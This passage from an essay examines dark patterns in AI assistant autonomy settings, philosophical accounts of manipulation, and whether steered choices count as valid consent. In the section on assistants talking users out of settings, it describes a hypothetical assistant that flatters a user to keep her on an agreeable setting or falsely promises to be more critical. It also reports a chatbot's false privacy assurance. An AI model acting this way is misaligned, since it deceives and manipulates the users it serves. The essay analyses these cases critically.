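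The ruling applies only in the Netherlands, and Article 25 covers online platforms, which may not include chat assistants. But the ruling's reasoning applies fairly well to assistants. The café user picks Critical deliberately, and she isn't deciding to return to Supportive when she opens a new conversation the next day. An assistant may need a few exceptions to keeping a user's setting, for example if the company retires the model behind it, but it could then tell her and ask what she wants instead.

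It is unclear how many people use such a choice once it works. The European Commission evidently lacked good figures, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research on how often users change their recommendation settings. The court's orders will have helped the Dutch users who leave the profiled feed, even if most stay with it.

### What changes when the product talks

Joshi and colleagues looked for dark patterns that could occur in chatbots, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika. They collected hundreds of patterns from earlier research, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and arrived at 37. These fall into five areas: the use of personal data, misleading information, engagement at the expense of autonomy, false emotional connection, and pressure to pay. The method shows which patterns are possible, with some examples, but not how common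 they are.

When someone has used ChatGPT for a long time, it may show a pop-up suggesting a break. In one version, "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the other option is small plain text reading "This was helpful", which hardly makes clear that it leads out of the conversation. The reminder is meant to help people stop, but its design makes it easiest to continue. OpenAI could answer that a person in the middle of a task usually does want to continue, and that anyone can close the app. Without data on how many people stop under different designs, it is hard to know how much the black button matters.

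As an example of a lost feature, Joshi and colleagues describe a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work because the system deleted the whole history. They classify this as coercion, but it could also be a badly explained privacy control, since some people who withdraw consent would want their data deleted. Either way, people who hear the story may hesitate to change other settings.

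They also list sycophancy itself as a dark pattern. This extends the idea from the settings screen to the conversation and removes the division between a setting and what it controls. If flattery is a dark pattern, then Supportive could be both a menu option and a dark pattern. For judging the menu, it is clearer to keep the two apart, because a company could present Supportive and Critical fairly and still offer an assistant that flatters, or deceptively steer people toward an assistant that gives excellent advice.

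Shi and colleagues studied whether people notice dark patterns in conversations with chatbots. In their study, presented at the CHI conference in April 2026, 34 participants read 11 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary chatbot reply with one that contained a dark pattern. Participants readily objected to chatbots that claimed false authority, pried into private matters, seemed to have something to sell, or agreed without giving reasons. They often overlooked politeness, flattery and long-windedness, which resemble normal chatbot behavior, especially when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgment.

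Some participants recognized a dark pattern and liked it anyway because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user. The study shows that these reactions exist, but 34 people are too few to show how widespread they are. It probably also overstates how much people notice, because participants saw a neutral reply beside the dark one, which nobody sees in an actual conversation.

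### When the assistant talks a user out of a setting

The assistant can also steer users in conversation, outside the settings screen. The café user may never open the settings menu and may instead write, "Can you be tougher on my plans?" The assistant could answer that it can, but that many people find this discouraging, that she has been making wonderful progress, and that perhaps they should carry on as they are. If she agrees, the company will have no record that she tried to change anything.

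This example is invented, and no study seems to have measured how often assistants do this, but at least one chatbot has given a similar false assurance. When Joshi and colleagues told Meta's chatbot they wanted to share a secret, it promised not to "tell a soul", although companies can read such conversations. A chatbot that gives false assurances about privacy could also give them about its own candour. It could reply "Of course, I'll be more critical from now on" without changing any setting, then go back to praise in the next conversation. The user would have no way of seeing the reset, because the only sign of the change was the assistant's reply.

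The model may learn to defend the agreeable setting without anyone at the company writing that reply, if training rewards answers after which users return and people on that setting return more often. Shi and colleagues include behavior that emerges from training in their definition of dark patterns in language models. Such behavior is hard to prove. The Amsterdam judge could open Instagram on an Android phone and see that the switch was behind the logo, but an assistant may word its answer differently for every user, and Joshi and colleagues warn that even their test conversations may not come out the same way twice.

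An assistant can still have good reasons to question a change. Someone who asks for merciless criticism at two in the morning after losing her job might be glad to be asked, "Are you sure you want that tonight?" And if she chose Critical to guard against her own fondness for praise, an assistant that asks why she wants to leave it is doing roughly what she wanted. In both cases it should tell her the truth about what the settings do and, once she has answered, make the change without raising the matter again. The reply about her wonderful progress is untrue if she hasn't made any.

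## When steering a choice counts as manipulation

If the assistant tries to keep the café user on Supportive by praising progress she hasn't made, most people would call that manipulation. Fewer would say the same if Supportive were already selected when she arrived. People who call an influence manipulation usually mean that it affects someone's decision in the wrong way, even if the decision turns out well. Philosophers place manipulation somewhere between giving people reasons and forcing them, but they disagree about where it begins.

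The way a company orders the options on a screen can be manipulative, even though every screen has to put some option first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) answers a similar appeal to inevitability with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but Jones, on his way to a job interview, uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse that bump. Likewise, nothing forces a company to arrange its buttons to keep people using the product.

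### Six versions of the settings screen

Whether a screen manipulates people can depend on facts they can't see, such as why the company chose it. In every version below except the tested screen, the designers picked the layout because people on the Supportive setting return more often. These designers don't know which setting would suit a particular newcomer.

- Plain default: Supportive comes preselected, with Critical beside it and a Continue button underneath.
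- Disclosed default: the same screen carries the notice "We have preselected Supportive because people who use it come back more often."
- One-sided label: nothing is preselected, but the Supportive button says "People enjoy these conversations more." This is true. The company's tests also found that people learned more with Critical, which the screen doesn't mention.
- False claim: nothing is preselected, but the Supportive button says "Most users prefer this." In fact, users are evenly split.
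- Buried option: the screen shows only Supportive and Continue, and Critical is three menus deep.
- Tested screen: this looks exactly like the plain default, but it beat eleven other screens in an A/B test that counted active days. Nobody on the team has asked why it won.

### Four definitions

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence. On their view, someone manipulates a person by deliberately influencing her decision in a way that she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The influence typically exploits a weakness in how people decide, such as a tendency to trust defaults. It can be hidden even when its cause is visible, because people make reasonable assumptions about why things are arranged as they are. If the café user takes the default as advice, but the company chose it to bring people back, the influence is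 hidden from her even though she can see the button.

The usual objection is that some manipulation happens in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. The guilt trip may be obvious to her, but it still seems manipulative. Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it. A user who knows that the "Most users prefer this" label is false would then not count as manipulated, even though the company treated her the same as everyone else.

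Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting levers in another person's mind. The levers are beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to those relevant to her situation. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions should fit the circumstances. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from what the manipulator considers its ideal setting. A true statement can therefore be manipulative if someone uses it to distract from what matters. An omission can also be manipulative, as when a charity collector doesn't mention how much of the money goes on overheads.

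Noggle judges people by their own view of the ideal, so an advertiser who sincerely believes his false claims doesn't manipulate anyone, just as a person who believes the earth is flat doesn't lie by saying so. Noggle accepts this and adds that such people may be at fault in other ways. A more common objection is that definitions of this kind miss manipulation by pressure. A teenager who nags for a new phone may get his parents to give in without giving them any false belief or unsuitable feeling.

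A third approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two readings of "bypass", each with a problem. On a strict reading, the influence produces behavior without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Hardly anything in ordinary life meets that standard, and Janice's guilt trip does not. On a loose reading, any non-rational influence counts, so graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview would be manipulation. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation damages reasoning instead of bypassing it. For example, Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons and turns it against her. But this leaves open which reasons count, since what is prudent for her may differ from what is moral or from what she believes.

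Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator tries to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. Whether influence is manipulative therefore depends on why the method was chosen. Reminders from the meditation app Headspace, for example, aren't manipulative if its makers send them to show people why they might want to meditate, but they are if the aim is to raise engagement no matter what, even if some users benefit.

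Critics can object that this covers far too much. A baker who puts warm bread by the door because the smell sells it would count as manipulative, since he isn't trying to show customers their reasons for buying bread. Klenk concedes that very many economic interactions would count, but says that "manipulative" need not mean "wrong". Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renames carelessness "indifference", because manipulators often plan with great care, and admits that it is still hard to avoid classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

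### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each definition to the six screens. "Loose only" means the screen bypasses the user's reasoning only if every non-rational influence counts as bypassing.

| Screen | Hidden influence | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Bypassed reasoning | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain default | Yes, if she takes it as advice | Yes, if the designers expect her to take it as advice | Loose only | Yes |
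| Disclosed default | No | No | Loose only | Yes |
| One-sided label | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| False claim | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Buried option | Yes | Yes | Loose only | Yes |
| Tested screen | No | No | Loose only | Yes |

The verdicts on the false claim count heavily against the idea that manipulation works by bypassing reasoning. Someone who reads "Most users prefer this" and concludes that she would probably prefer it too is reasoning quite well from a false premise. On the loose reading, the company would manipulate her with an honest notice about a default but not with a lie. Renzo's version avoids this result, because a company that lies to her uses her ability to reason to mislead her.

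The disclosed default is not manipulative under the hidden-influence or faulty-belief definitions, because the notice tells the user what the company is doing and gives her no false belief. But the notice explains only why the company preselected Supportive, not why she might want to keep it. The default is still manipulative under Klenk's definition, careless influence, because the company would have used it whether or not it helped her see which setting suited her.

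The one-sided label is a harder case for Klenk's account, since enjoyment is a real reason to choose Supportive. He discusses an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which a politician gives voters good arguments only because she thinks good arguments will win the election. Klenk considers her manipulative because she would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had worked better. The same reasoning applies to designers who kept the line about enjoyment because it increased taps. Including the line to help people choose would not be careless influence, but designers with that aim would have had little reason to leave out the result about learning.

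The hidden and faulty-belief definitions agree on the cases in the table, but they can differ if the details change. Suppose a cynical user assumes that every company preselects whatever pays best. The plain default hides nothing from her, so it doesn't manipulate her under Susser and his colleagues' definition. Under Noggle's definition, designers who expected her to take the default as advice still acted manipulatively because they tried to mislead her, even though they failed.

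The buried option also affects people differently. A newcomer who has never heard of Critical fails to consider a relevant option, as the designers intended. Another user knows that Critical exists but gives up at the second menu. Nobody has misled her or hidden anything from her, so on both definitions the menus obstruct her without manipulating her, though her complaint may be just as serious. Noggle excludes cases in which someone changes a person's circumstances without acting on her mind, and compares the difference between acting on circumstances and acting on minds to that between herding cattle and riding a horse.

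Klenk's definition counts all six screens as manipulative, because nobody chose any of them to help users see their reasons. A designer can't use it to decide which screen to fix first. That is a serious weakness if calling something manipulative is still meant as an accusation, because a lie and an honestly explained default deserve different responses.

Perhaps no definition can capture every case. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. On that view, the false claim is close to the clearest cases and the disclosed default is far from them. Barnhill suggests that agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the accusation and asking what is wrong with it. For deliberately designed screens, Noggle's definition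 seems the most useful guide, because it depends on what the designers wanted the user to believe and whether they thought it was true. It is less helpful for judging pressure, and of little help with the tested screen.

### Whether a company can manipulate without intending to

The tested screen and the plain default look identical, and a user who takes either as advice makes the same mistake. If manipulation depends on intention, she would have to read the company's internal messages to find out whether it had manipulated her, which would be odd. Noggle still requires an intention, partly because people can't obey a rule against manipulation if they can't tell when they are breaking it. He thinks people can always know what they themselves are attempting.

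Other philosophers doubt that people know their own intentions so well. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she feels neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, which seems to be the point of giving them, but Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone by trying to get them to do something while being reckless about how.

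The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies these ideas to an algorithm that tries out variants of an interface and keeps whichever raises engagement, which is almost exactly how the tested screen came about. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, or that it requires intention and the algorithm therefore doesn't manipulate anyone. Some philosophers take a middle position, that technology can manipulate in a looser sense or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like". One could also blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent manipulative influence.

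Klenk looks at a design's function rather than anyone's intentions. A subscription that is hard to cancel functions to lock customers in, even if nobody at the company intended that. Similarly, the tested screen is in the product because it brings people back, which is why it appears in the table as careless influence even though nobody planned its effect.

But judging a screen only by its function treats careful and careless teams alike. Imagine that one team keeps the winning screen without checking how it affects users. Another asks a sample of users what they thought the preselected button meant, compares the quality of the advice they later received, and keeps the screen only after finding no problem. Both screens are there because they raise the number of active days, so Klenk's test doesn't distinguish them. Baron's idea of recklessness does, because only the first team failed to check.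 It also partly answers Noggle's worry about rules, since a team can know whether it has checked even if it can't know every effect of its screen.

A company can therefore manipulate users without intending to mislead them, if it wants something from them and is at fault for not finding out how it gets it. A team that tests defaults for a living is at fault because experiments on defaults have been published for more than twenty years, though a team that ran such a test before anyone understood defaults would have had an excuse. The same reasoning applies to a model that learns in training to talk users out of choosing Critical.

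The company is more at fault if it keeps the screen after an analyst reports that the default won because people took it as advice. Yet even then it might not count as manipulating them on Noggle's definition, because it foresees that people will have a false belief but isn't necessarily trying to give them one. That seems too lenient, since the company now knows how its screen influences people and has decided that the extra active days are worth it.

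### Whether disclosed influence can manipulate

Susser and his colleagues don't count cases like Janice's guilt trip as manipulation. They argue that once a person knows about an influence, she can weigh it like any other consideration. In their view, if the influence is too strong to resist, she has been coerced. If she can resist but doesn't, she has acted for a bad reason, but the decision is still hers.

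This is convincing for a user who reads the notice about people coming back more often, decides she doesn't mind, and keeps Supportive. It is less convincing for Zaire, a woman Klenk imagines working in online marketing. As she approaches thirty, she sees more ads for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Her knowledge doesn't seem to protect her much. The experiments in which defaults worked about as well after disclosure suggest she may not be unusual, although some participants may have noticed the default and been happy with it.

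Pressure on a settings screen is a clearer case of open manipulation. A Critical button that reads "No thanks, I don't need encouragement" pressures the user openly, as does a prompt that suggests a friendlier style every two weeks. Several philosophers hold that pressure short of coercion is enough for manipulation, even when the person knows exactly what is happening.

Noggle's 2025 book, as described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tries to cover both trickery and pressure with one definition: manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery leads them to mistaken beliefs or feelings, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgment. A user who still thinks Critical is better for her, but taps "Yes" on the tenth prompt to make the prompts stop, has made a mistake in Noggle's sense. Another user who saw the same prompts may tap "Yes" because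 she has changed her mind, which is not a mistake. It is uncertain whether pressure generally works this way, since people sometimes sensibly give in to nagging because they have better things to do.

Disclosure is therefore a good answer to an accusation of trickery, but not to an accusation of pressure. A disclosed default with Critical right beside it doesn't pressure anyone, so someone who objects to it needs a different reason, for instance that the company shouldn't favour its own interests when it sets a default.

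### Legal tests that look at the effect on users

Noggle doubts that manipulation is a good target for blame or punishment by strangers, because to prove it they would have to find out what the influencer thought the other person ought to believe or feel. Legal definitions often avoid this problem because they are based on what a design does to users. *Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns* (Lechevalier, 2024) describes dark patterns as deceptive or manipulative techniques that "substantially subvert or alter" a user's autonomy, decision-making or choices. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which the Amsterdam judge applied to Meta's resets, works similarly.

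A test of effects has an advantage over Noggle's definition because it treats the tested screen and the plain default alike, but it requires a baseline for comparison. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes dark patterns as tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. In the earlier example, the 15 of every 100 users who wanted Critical but couldn't find it in the menus would clearly have chosen it otherwise. It is unclear what the 60 who follow any default would have chosen, because that depends on which other screen they would have seen. A regulator could decide to compare every default with a screen that has none, but that decision would be a judgment about fairness and wouldn't show what these users wanted.

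A test based on effects can also miss a lie. If a false claim that most users prefer Supportive changes the choice of only two people in 100, a court might not consider the effect substantial. Legislators can address this by banning specific practices. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times. A false claim about what most users prefer is much like these, since both give people false information about other customers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

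Many legal texts use the word "manipulate", so the philosophers' disagreement about its meaning still affects them. The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that EU laws also describe dark patterns with words such as "deceive", "subvert" and "materially distort", and that this variety has caused confusion. A company could comply by adding a notice to its default if a court understood "manipulate" as hidden influence, but the notice would make no difference if the court adopted Klenk's definition.

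Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that the main problem with the existing tests is that they examine individual decisions. Suppose a company makes twenty small changes to its onboarding screen in a year, and each moves one more user in 100 to Supportive. A court that examined any single change would probably find its effect trivial, but the twenty changes together would move 20 users in 100. Albert and colleagues want the law to address the conflict of interest between company and user that produces such designs. They would also shift the burden of proof from users to companies, which would have to show that their designs don't exploit users.

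This would bring the law closer to Klenk's question of why the company chose the design. That question may be easier to answer if the company chose the screen through an A/B test, because the test record shows which measure decided the winner. A designer who chose the screen without a test might say she thought newcomers would like Supportive, whether or not that was true.

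## Does steering make the choice invalid?

Suppose the café fails and its owner complains that her assistant praised a bad plan. The company answers, "You chose this." She could reply that it designed the screen to get that choice out of her. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that her choice counts for nothing, since people buy couches from pushy salespeople every day and still own the couches. To defeat the company's answer, she needs an argument with four premises:

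1. A user's choice of setting is what justifies the way a configurable assistant treats her.
2. A choice can justify this only if it meets certain conditions, such as understanding and freedom from improper influence.
3. Steering by a company that profits from the result breaks these conditions.
4. Companies steer users' choice of autonomy settings in this way.

If the last three premises are true, her choice doesn't justify the assistant's behavior. This matters because of the first premise, since a company with some other justification would be little affected if her choice didn't provide one. Similar arguments arise outside AI. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) documents how American law has come to rely more on consent while doubts about consent's moral force have grown.

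### Having a choice and making one

Hardly anyone denies the starting point of *The Significance of Choice* (Scanlon, 1986), that it can make a crucial moral difference whether an outcome resulted from someone's choice. Philosophers disagree about why. On the will-based view, each person has a basic power to permit things by consenting to them, and her consent is valid only if it expresses her will. The café user could then say that she pressed a button to get to her first question and willed nothing about flattery.

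Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, argues against this view with the example of a gym that is closing. The gym warns its members that anything still in the lockers on 1 April will go to charity. One member means to collect his shoes but forgets. He never decided to give them up, yet the gym may give them away because he had a fair chance to fetch them. On this account, having a choice is what counts, even if the person never makes one.

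This seems to help the company. A user who pressed Continue out of inertia may not have made a decision that steering could invalidate, but the Critical setting was right beside the button, and she could have switched to it on any day since. The first premise is therefore too simple, because the company can defend itself by pointing to the option she had, even if she never made a choice.

However, the company must now show that it gave her the choice under good enough conditions. Scanlon thinks people have several reasons to want outcomes to depend on their choices. The results are more likely to suit them, as when they order their own food at a restaurant. Some things, such as a present, mean more if the giver picked them. A teenager whose mother insists on choosing her clothes may feel humiliated. But if the menu is in a language the diner can't read, she may do better to let a friend order.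 A newcomer who sees only "Supportive" and "Critical" is not much better off than that diner, because she can read the words but doesn't know what she would get.

Scanlon asks whether a person had as much protection against a bad outcome as she could reasonably ask for, given the stakes and the burden on others of providing more. The gym told the member what he would lose and when. The café user gets no notice when her assistant leaves out an objection, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described an agreeing chatbot as objective. Her freedom to switch therefore protects her less than it seems to. A message after two weeks explaining what Supportive leaves out would burden the company very little, so it is reasonable to ask for one.

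*Scanlon on substantive responsibility* argues that Scanlon is right to look at people's opportunities but values them in the wrong way. An opportunity is worth more to someone who, given how she tends to choose, is well placed to get the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones. In the invented example of the "(recommended)" label, 80 in 100 new users picked the setting that suited them when the screen had no label, but only 55 did when it had one. Both screens offer the same options, but the labelled one gives users a much poorer opportunity, especially those who tend to trust labels.

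Steering can therefore undermine a user's opportunity to choose as well as her decision. If Critical is three menus deep and the café user has never heard of it, the company can't defend itself by saying she could have chosen it. If Critical is next to the button, that defense is stronger, though how strong depends on how much a newcomer can know and how much is at stake.

### How good the choice has to be

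Medicine has the best-developed account of what makes a choice valid. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, lists competence, adequate information and voluntariness as the conditions. Without them, an operation may amount to battery even if the patient said yes.

Ordinary purchases have to meet a lower standard of consent than medical decisions. Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed*, points out that someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing the risk of serious injury, even if she would not have bought it had she known. The same ignorance about an operation might void her consent. He suggests this is because medical decisions usually have higher stakes, and because doctors know things that patients can't be expected to find out for themselves. He extends the point to wording. A patient who accepts surgery when told it has a 90 per cent chance of survival, but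 would refuse it if told it has a 10 per cent chance of death, has not validly consented. A customer swayed by "90 per cent of riders are satisfied" has still validly bought a bicycle.

Choosing an autonomy setting falls somewhere between buying a bicycle and consenting to an operation. The company may have compared both settings on millions of people, while a new user has tried neither, so their knowledge is about as unequal as a doctor's and a patient's. But she can reverse the choice, and it matters little for most requests. It matters more when she asks about her savings. Her choice seems valid enough to decide how warmly the assistant speaks to her, but not whether it keeps quiet about a flaw in her plan that could ruin her.

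It also matters what the user agreed to. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, use the example of a person who asks a friend to pierce her ears. She permits only that, and implicitly doesn't permit dirty equipment. Tapping Supportive plausibly permits encouragement. But many users would assume that a supportive adviser still mentions a serious problem. If so, a company whose assistant leaves such problems out has gone beyond their choice, even if the screen steered nobody.

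Philosophers of sexual consent disagree about whether validity comes in degrees. Some hold that consent given under minor pressure is partially valid, so it makes a wrong less serious but doesn't remove it. Neil Manson extends the idea of degrees to deception. In his view, a lie voids consent only if it hides a strong deal breaker, a fact that would have put the person off even if her life had gone rather differently. Suppose Owen, who is married, tells Riya he is single because she won't sleep with married men. If a slightly different upbringing would have left her indifferent to whether he was married, the deal breaker is weak and Manson would count her consent as valid.

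Bromwich and Millum disagree. They argue that Riya does mind, Owen knows it, and he controls her decision just as fully even if she could easily have been someone who didn't mind. They accept that threats vary in strength, but think a lie about a deal breaker either determines the person's decision or doesn't.

Their distinction works well for settings screens. Pressure ranges from one extra confirmation screen to a year of fortnightly prompts, so a choice made under it can reasonably count for more or less, depending on how strong the pressure was. By contrast, if the false claim that most users prefer Supportive moves 10 users in every 100, those 10 have not made a valid choice, and the other 90 have. The company might object that it had no reason to think the lie would sway any particular person. That may excuse someone who lies to a single stranger, but it would be odd if it also excused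 a company that lies to millions, knowing the lie will sway a tenth of them.

Ignorance without deception is less damaging. In another of Bromwich and Millum's examples, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither of them knows that the skis belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Her consent is still valid, because Candace could not use a fact she didn't have to control the decision. By contrast, a doctor who lists a drug's side effects and leaves out a serious one deceives the patient without stating anything false. A company that has never compared the advice people get under each setting is more like Candace. One that has found the advice worse under Supportive, and then presents a comparison of the settings without mentioning it, is more like the doctor. (This could reward companies for not looking, unless they also have some duty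 to check.)

Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, argues that consent is normally invalid when it results from someone attaching a penalty to refusal. Suppose the company switches off memory and file uploads for users of Critical, and a user returns to Supportive to get them back. This principle gives a reason to think her choice is invalid, provided the loss is a penalty. It looks like one if she has paid for uploads and the company could easily provide them, but not if Critical runs on a model that can't read files.

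The strength of an influence doesn't determine whether it invalidates a choice. Kiener compares an offer of a million pounds for a sofa with a threat to beat the owner unless she sells it. The offer may be harder to resist, yet only the threat voids the sale. Likewise, choices steered by a visible default that moves 60 users in 100 are not necessarily less valid than choices steered by a lie that moves two in 100.

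### Whether steering is unavoidable

The best-known defence of steering is that designers can't avoid it. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, argue that some paternalism in presenting choices is inevitable, and that designers should therefore steer people toward what is good for them without removing any options. Elsewhere, they add that the alternatives, such as picking options that leave people sicker or worse off, are unattractive. A company that steers users' choice of autonomy settings could likewise say that some setting had to come first and each one needed a name.

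Every layout steers users, but a company doesn't have to choose one based on how much money the layout makes. A restaurant guide has to list restaurants in some order, but its readers can still object if it sells the top spot. Thaler and Sunstein also argue that designers should use the layout that best serves the people choosing, so their argument doesn't justify a layout chosen to benefit the designer.

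Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), make a related reply. They accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible when a designer cannot avoid it. They add that some designs, such as making people choose, counteract human weaknesses without pushing anyone toward one option. They also argue that calculated shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another", even where people would have been just as prone to error without any design. On this view, putting Supportive first by accident is morally different from putting it first to get more taps, even if the same number of people tap it.

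But a moral difference need not affect validity. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* describes a salesman who truthfully says that 90 per cent of his couches last more than five years, knowing that he would sell fewer if he mentioned the 10 per cent that don't. He frames the facts for his own profit, but the customer's purchase is still valid. If it weren't, the paper argues, many ordinary sales would also be invalid, including meals ordered from a cleverly worded restaurant menu. Calling such framing irrational would not show that the purchase is invalid, because competent adults are entitled to make irrational decisions.

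The paper applies the same standard of consent to medicine. Doctors have a duty to benefit their patients, which salespeople usually don't have, and a doctor who frames the options against a patient's interests breaks that duty. But the patient's complaint is about the harm or the betrayal, not a lack of consent. If this reasoning extends from wording to defaults, the café user's tap is valid, and any complaint she has must be about something other than consent.

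Kiener, by contrast, thinks the purpose of an influence can bear on validity. He asks whether the person who obtained consent could justify their method to the person who gave it. In one of his two test cases, Betty has early-stage cancer and refuses surgery because she is racist and doesn't trust her black doctor. The medical team sends in a white nurse from her religious community, whom she is bound to believe, to tell her only that she should take the evidence seriously and then decide for herself. Betty does so and agrees to the operation because of the evidence. Kiener considers her consent valid because the influence left her free to pursue her own aims, even though it was hidden, was hard to resist and relied on her prejudice.

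In the other case, Alan has said in public that everyone should volunteer for medical research, though he never has. Carl, who runs a clinical trial and has a grudge against him, arranges to meet him on live television and asks him to take part. Alan sees what Carl is doing and is experienced enough to dodge the question, but he is tired and says yes. The influence was open and resistible, but Kiener considers Alan's consent void because Carl set a trap for his own ends and so failed in his duty as a researcher to a potential volunteer.

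The plain default resembles Carl's ambush in that it makes the user's decision serve the company's purposes. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, describes a similar worry that designers can rely on people who reason well under a nudge to guide themselves toward the designers' ends. But the consent in Carl's case fails partly because of duties that come with his job, and Kiener allows that consent obtained by such methods might be valid outside medicine.

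The third premise therefore depends on what an AI company owes its users. Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, rejects the use of psychological techniques to recruit more volunteers for medical trials, partly because it would reduce research ethics to the "ethics" of the marketplace. A company that sells an assistant is already in the marketplace, and when it persuades someone to subscribe, it is probably no worse than the couch salesman. But the autonomy setting determines how the assistant will treat her when she asks for advice about her job, her health or her savings, and people who ask for such advice usually have to trust the adviser. The more a company invites that trust, the weaker its case for being held only to a salesman's standards.

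Even by those standards, a user's valid choice of an autonomy setting doesn't excuse the provider if the setting is defective.

The fact that a company profits from a choice doesn't by itself void that choice, so the third premise is too broad. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that steering voids a choice when it determines the choice by a method the company could not justify to the user, such as lying or hiding an option. A visible default chosen to increase engagement is a borderline case. Whether the user could reasonably resent it depends on how high the stakes are and how far the company has presented itself as being on the user's side.

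### What companies have actually done

The fourth premise is the least certain. Experiments on other products show that presentation changes what people choose, and experiments on chatbots show that many people like being agreed with. OpenAI has tracked how often people return, and it once described a change to a default as giving users more choice.

None of this shows that any company has preselected an agreeable setting because it keeps people coming back. Showing that would require a company's test of a settings screen and a record of which measure the company used to pick the winner. Sunstein (2025) warns, as a risk rather than a finding, that self-interested actors might exploit people's biases through AI-powered tools that help consumers choose.

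The argument about AI settings therefore applies only if a company steers users in this way. It is still useful because the company itself claims "you chose this" and holds the evidence that would support that claim. If it has run the tests, it can show how many people would have picked Supportive on a different screen; otherwise, it doesn't know how well its users' choices reflect their preferences.

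There may also be less steering than the premise suggests. If most assistants are as affirming without special instructions as the one in Hall and Hart's experiment, people could have an agreeable assistant even if no screen steered them toward it. The company then could not say that users chose it, nor could users say that the company corrupted their choice.

### A user who would have picked Supportive anyway

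Now suppose the screen shows the false claim "Most users prefer this", but the café user has always liked encouragement and would have tapped Supportive anyway. It seems strange to tell her that her choice is invalid when the lie didn't affect it.

Chwang accepts the consent of a patient who did agree and would also have agreed under any other wording. The wording doesn't affect her decision, so there is no need to ask what a more rational version of her would have chosen. But he holds that, except in emergencies and similar cases, medicine requires actual consent with actual knowledge. A doctor who has told a patient nothing about the risks of an operation can't make up for it by saying that she would have agreed anyway. Chwang also rejects the excuse that a patient would have agreed if wording had no power over her, which is in any case almost impossible to check.

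The café user's choice is valid by this test. It is also valid on Bromwich and Millum's account, because the lie didn't control her decision. They would add that lying to her was still wrong, because she was entitled to decide without that kind of interference.

The case is harder if she taps Supportive because of the lie but, without it, would have stopped to think and tapped the same button. The lie caused her tap, so on the will-based view one could doubt that the tap expressed her own preference. Yet she has the setting she would have picked for herself. It seems best to say that she can complain about the lie but not about being on Supportive.

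The company can rarely use this defence against a particular person. In the earlier example with an agreeable default, only 20 of the 80 users who ended up with the agreeable setting would have chosen it under either default, and the company can't tell which 20. If one of the 80 complains, the reply "you would have chosen this regardless" is probably false.

People may also come to approve of a setting after they learn how the company got them to choose it. Bromwich and Millum argue that later approval doesn't make earlier consent valid, because a decision that someone else controlled doesn't become less controlled when the person changes her mind. By the same reasoning, regret doesn't make a sound choice invalid, so the café user's losses are not in themselves evidence that her choice was invalid. But unlike a patient who has had an operation, a user can choose again. If she learns that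 the claim was false and keeps Supportive when Critical is clearly visible, her new decision can justify what the assistant does from then on, but not what it did in the weeks before.

### A company that steers toward challenge

A company might instead find that people make better decisions on the Critical setting and preselect it for everyone, knowing that this will reduce active days. The third premise doesn't apply, because the company isn't steering for profit. If the profit motive were the only problem with steering, nobody could object to anything the company did to get people onto Critical.

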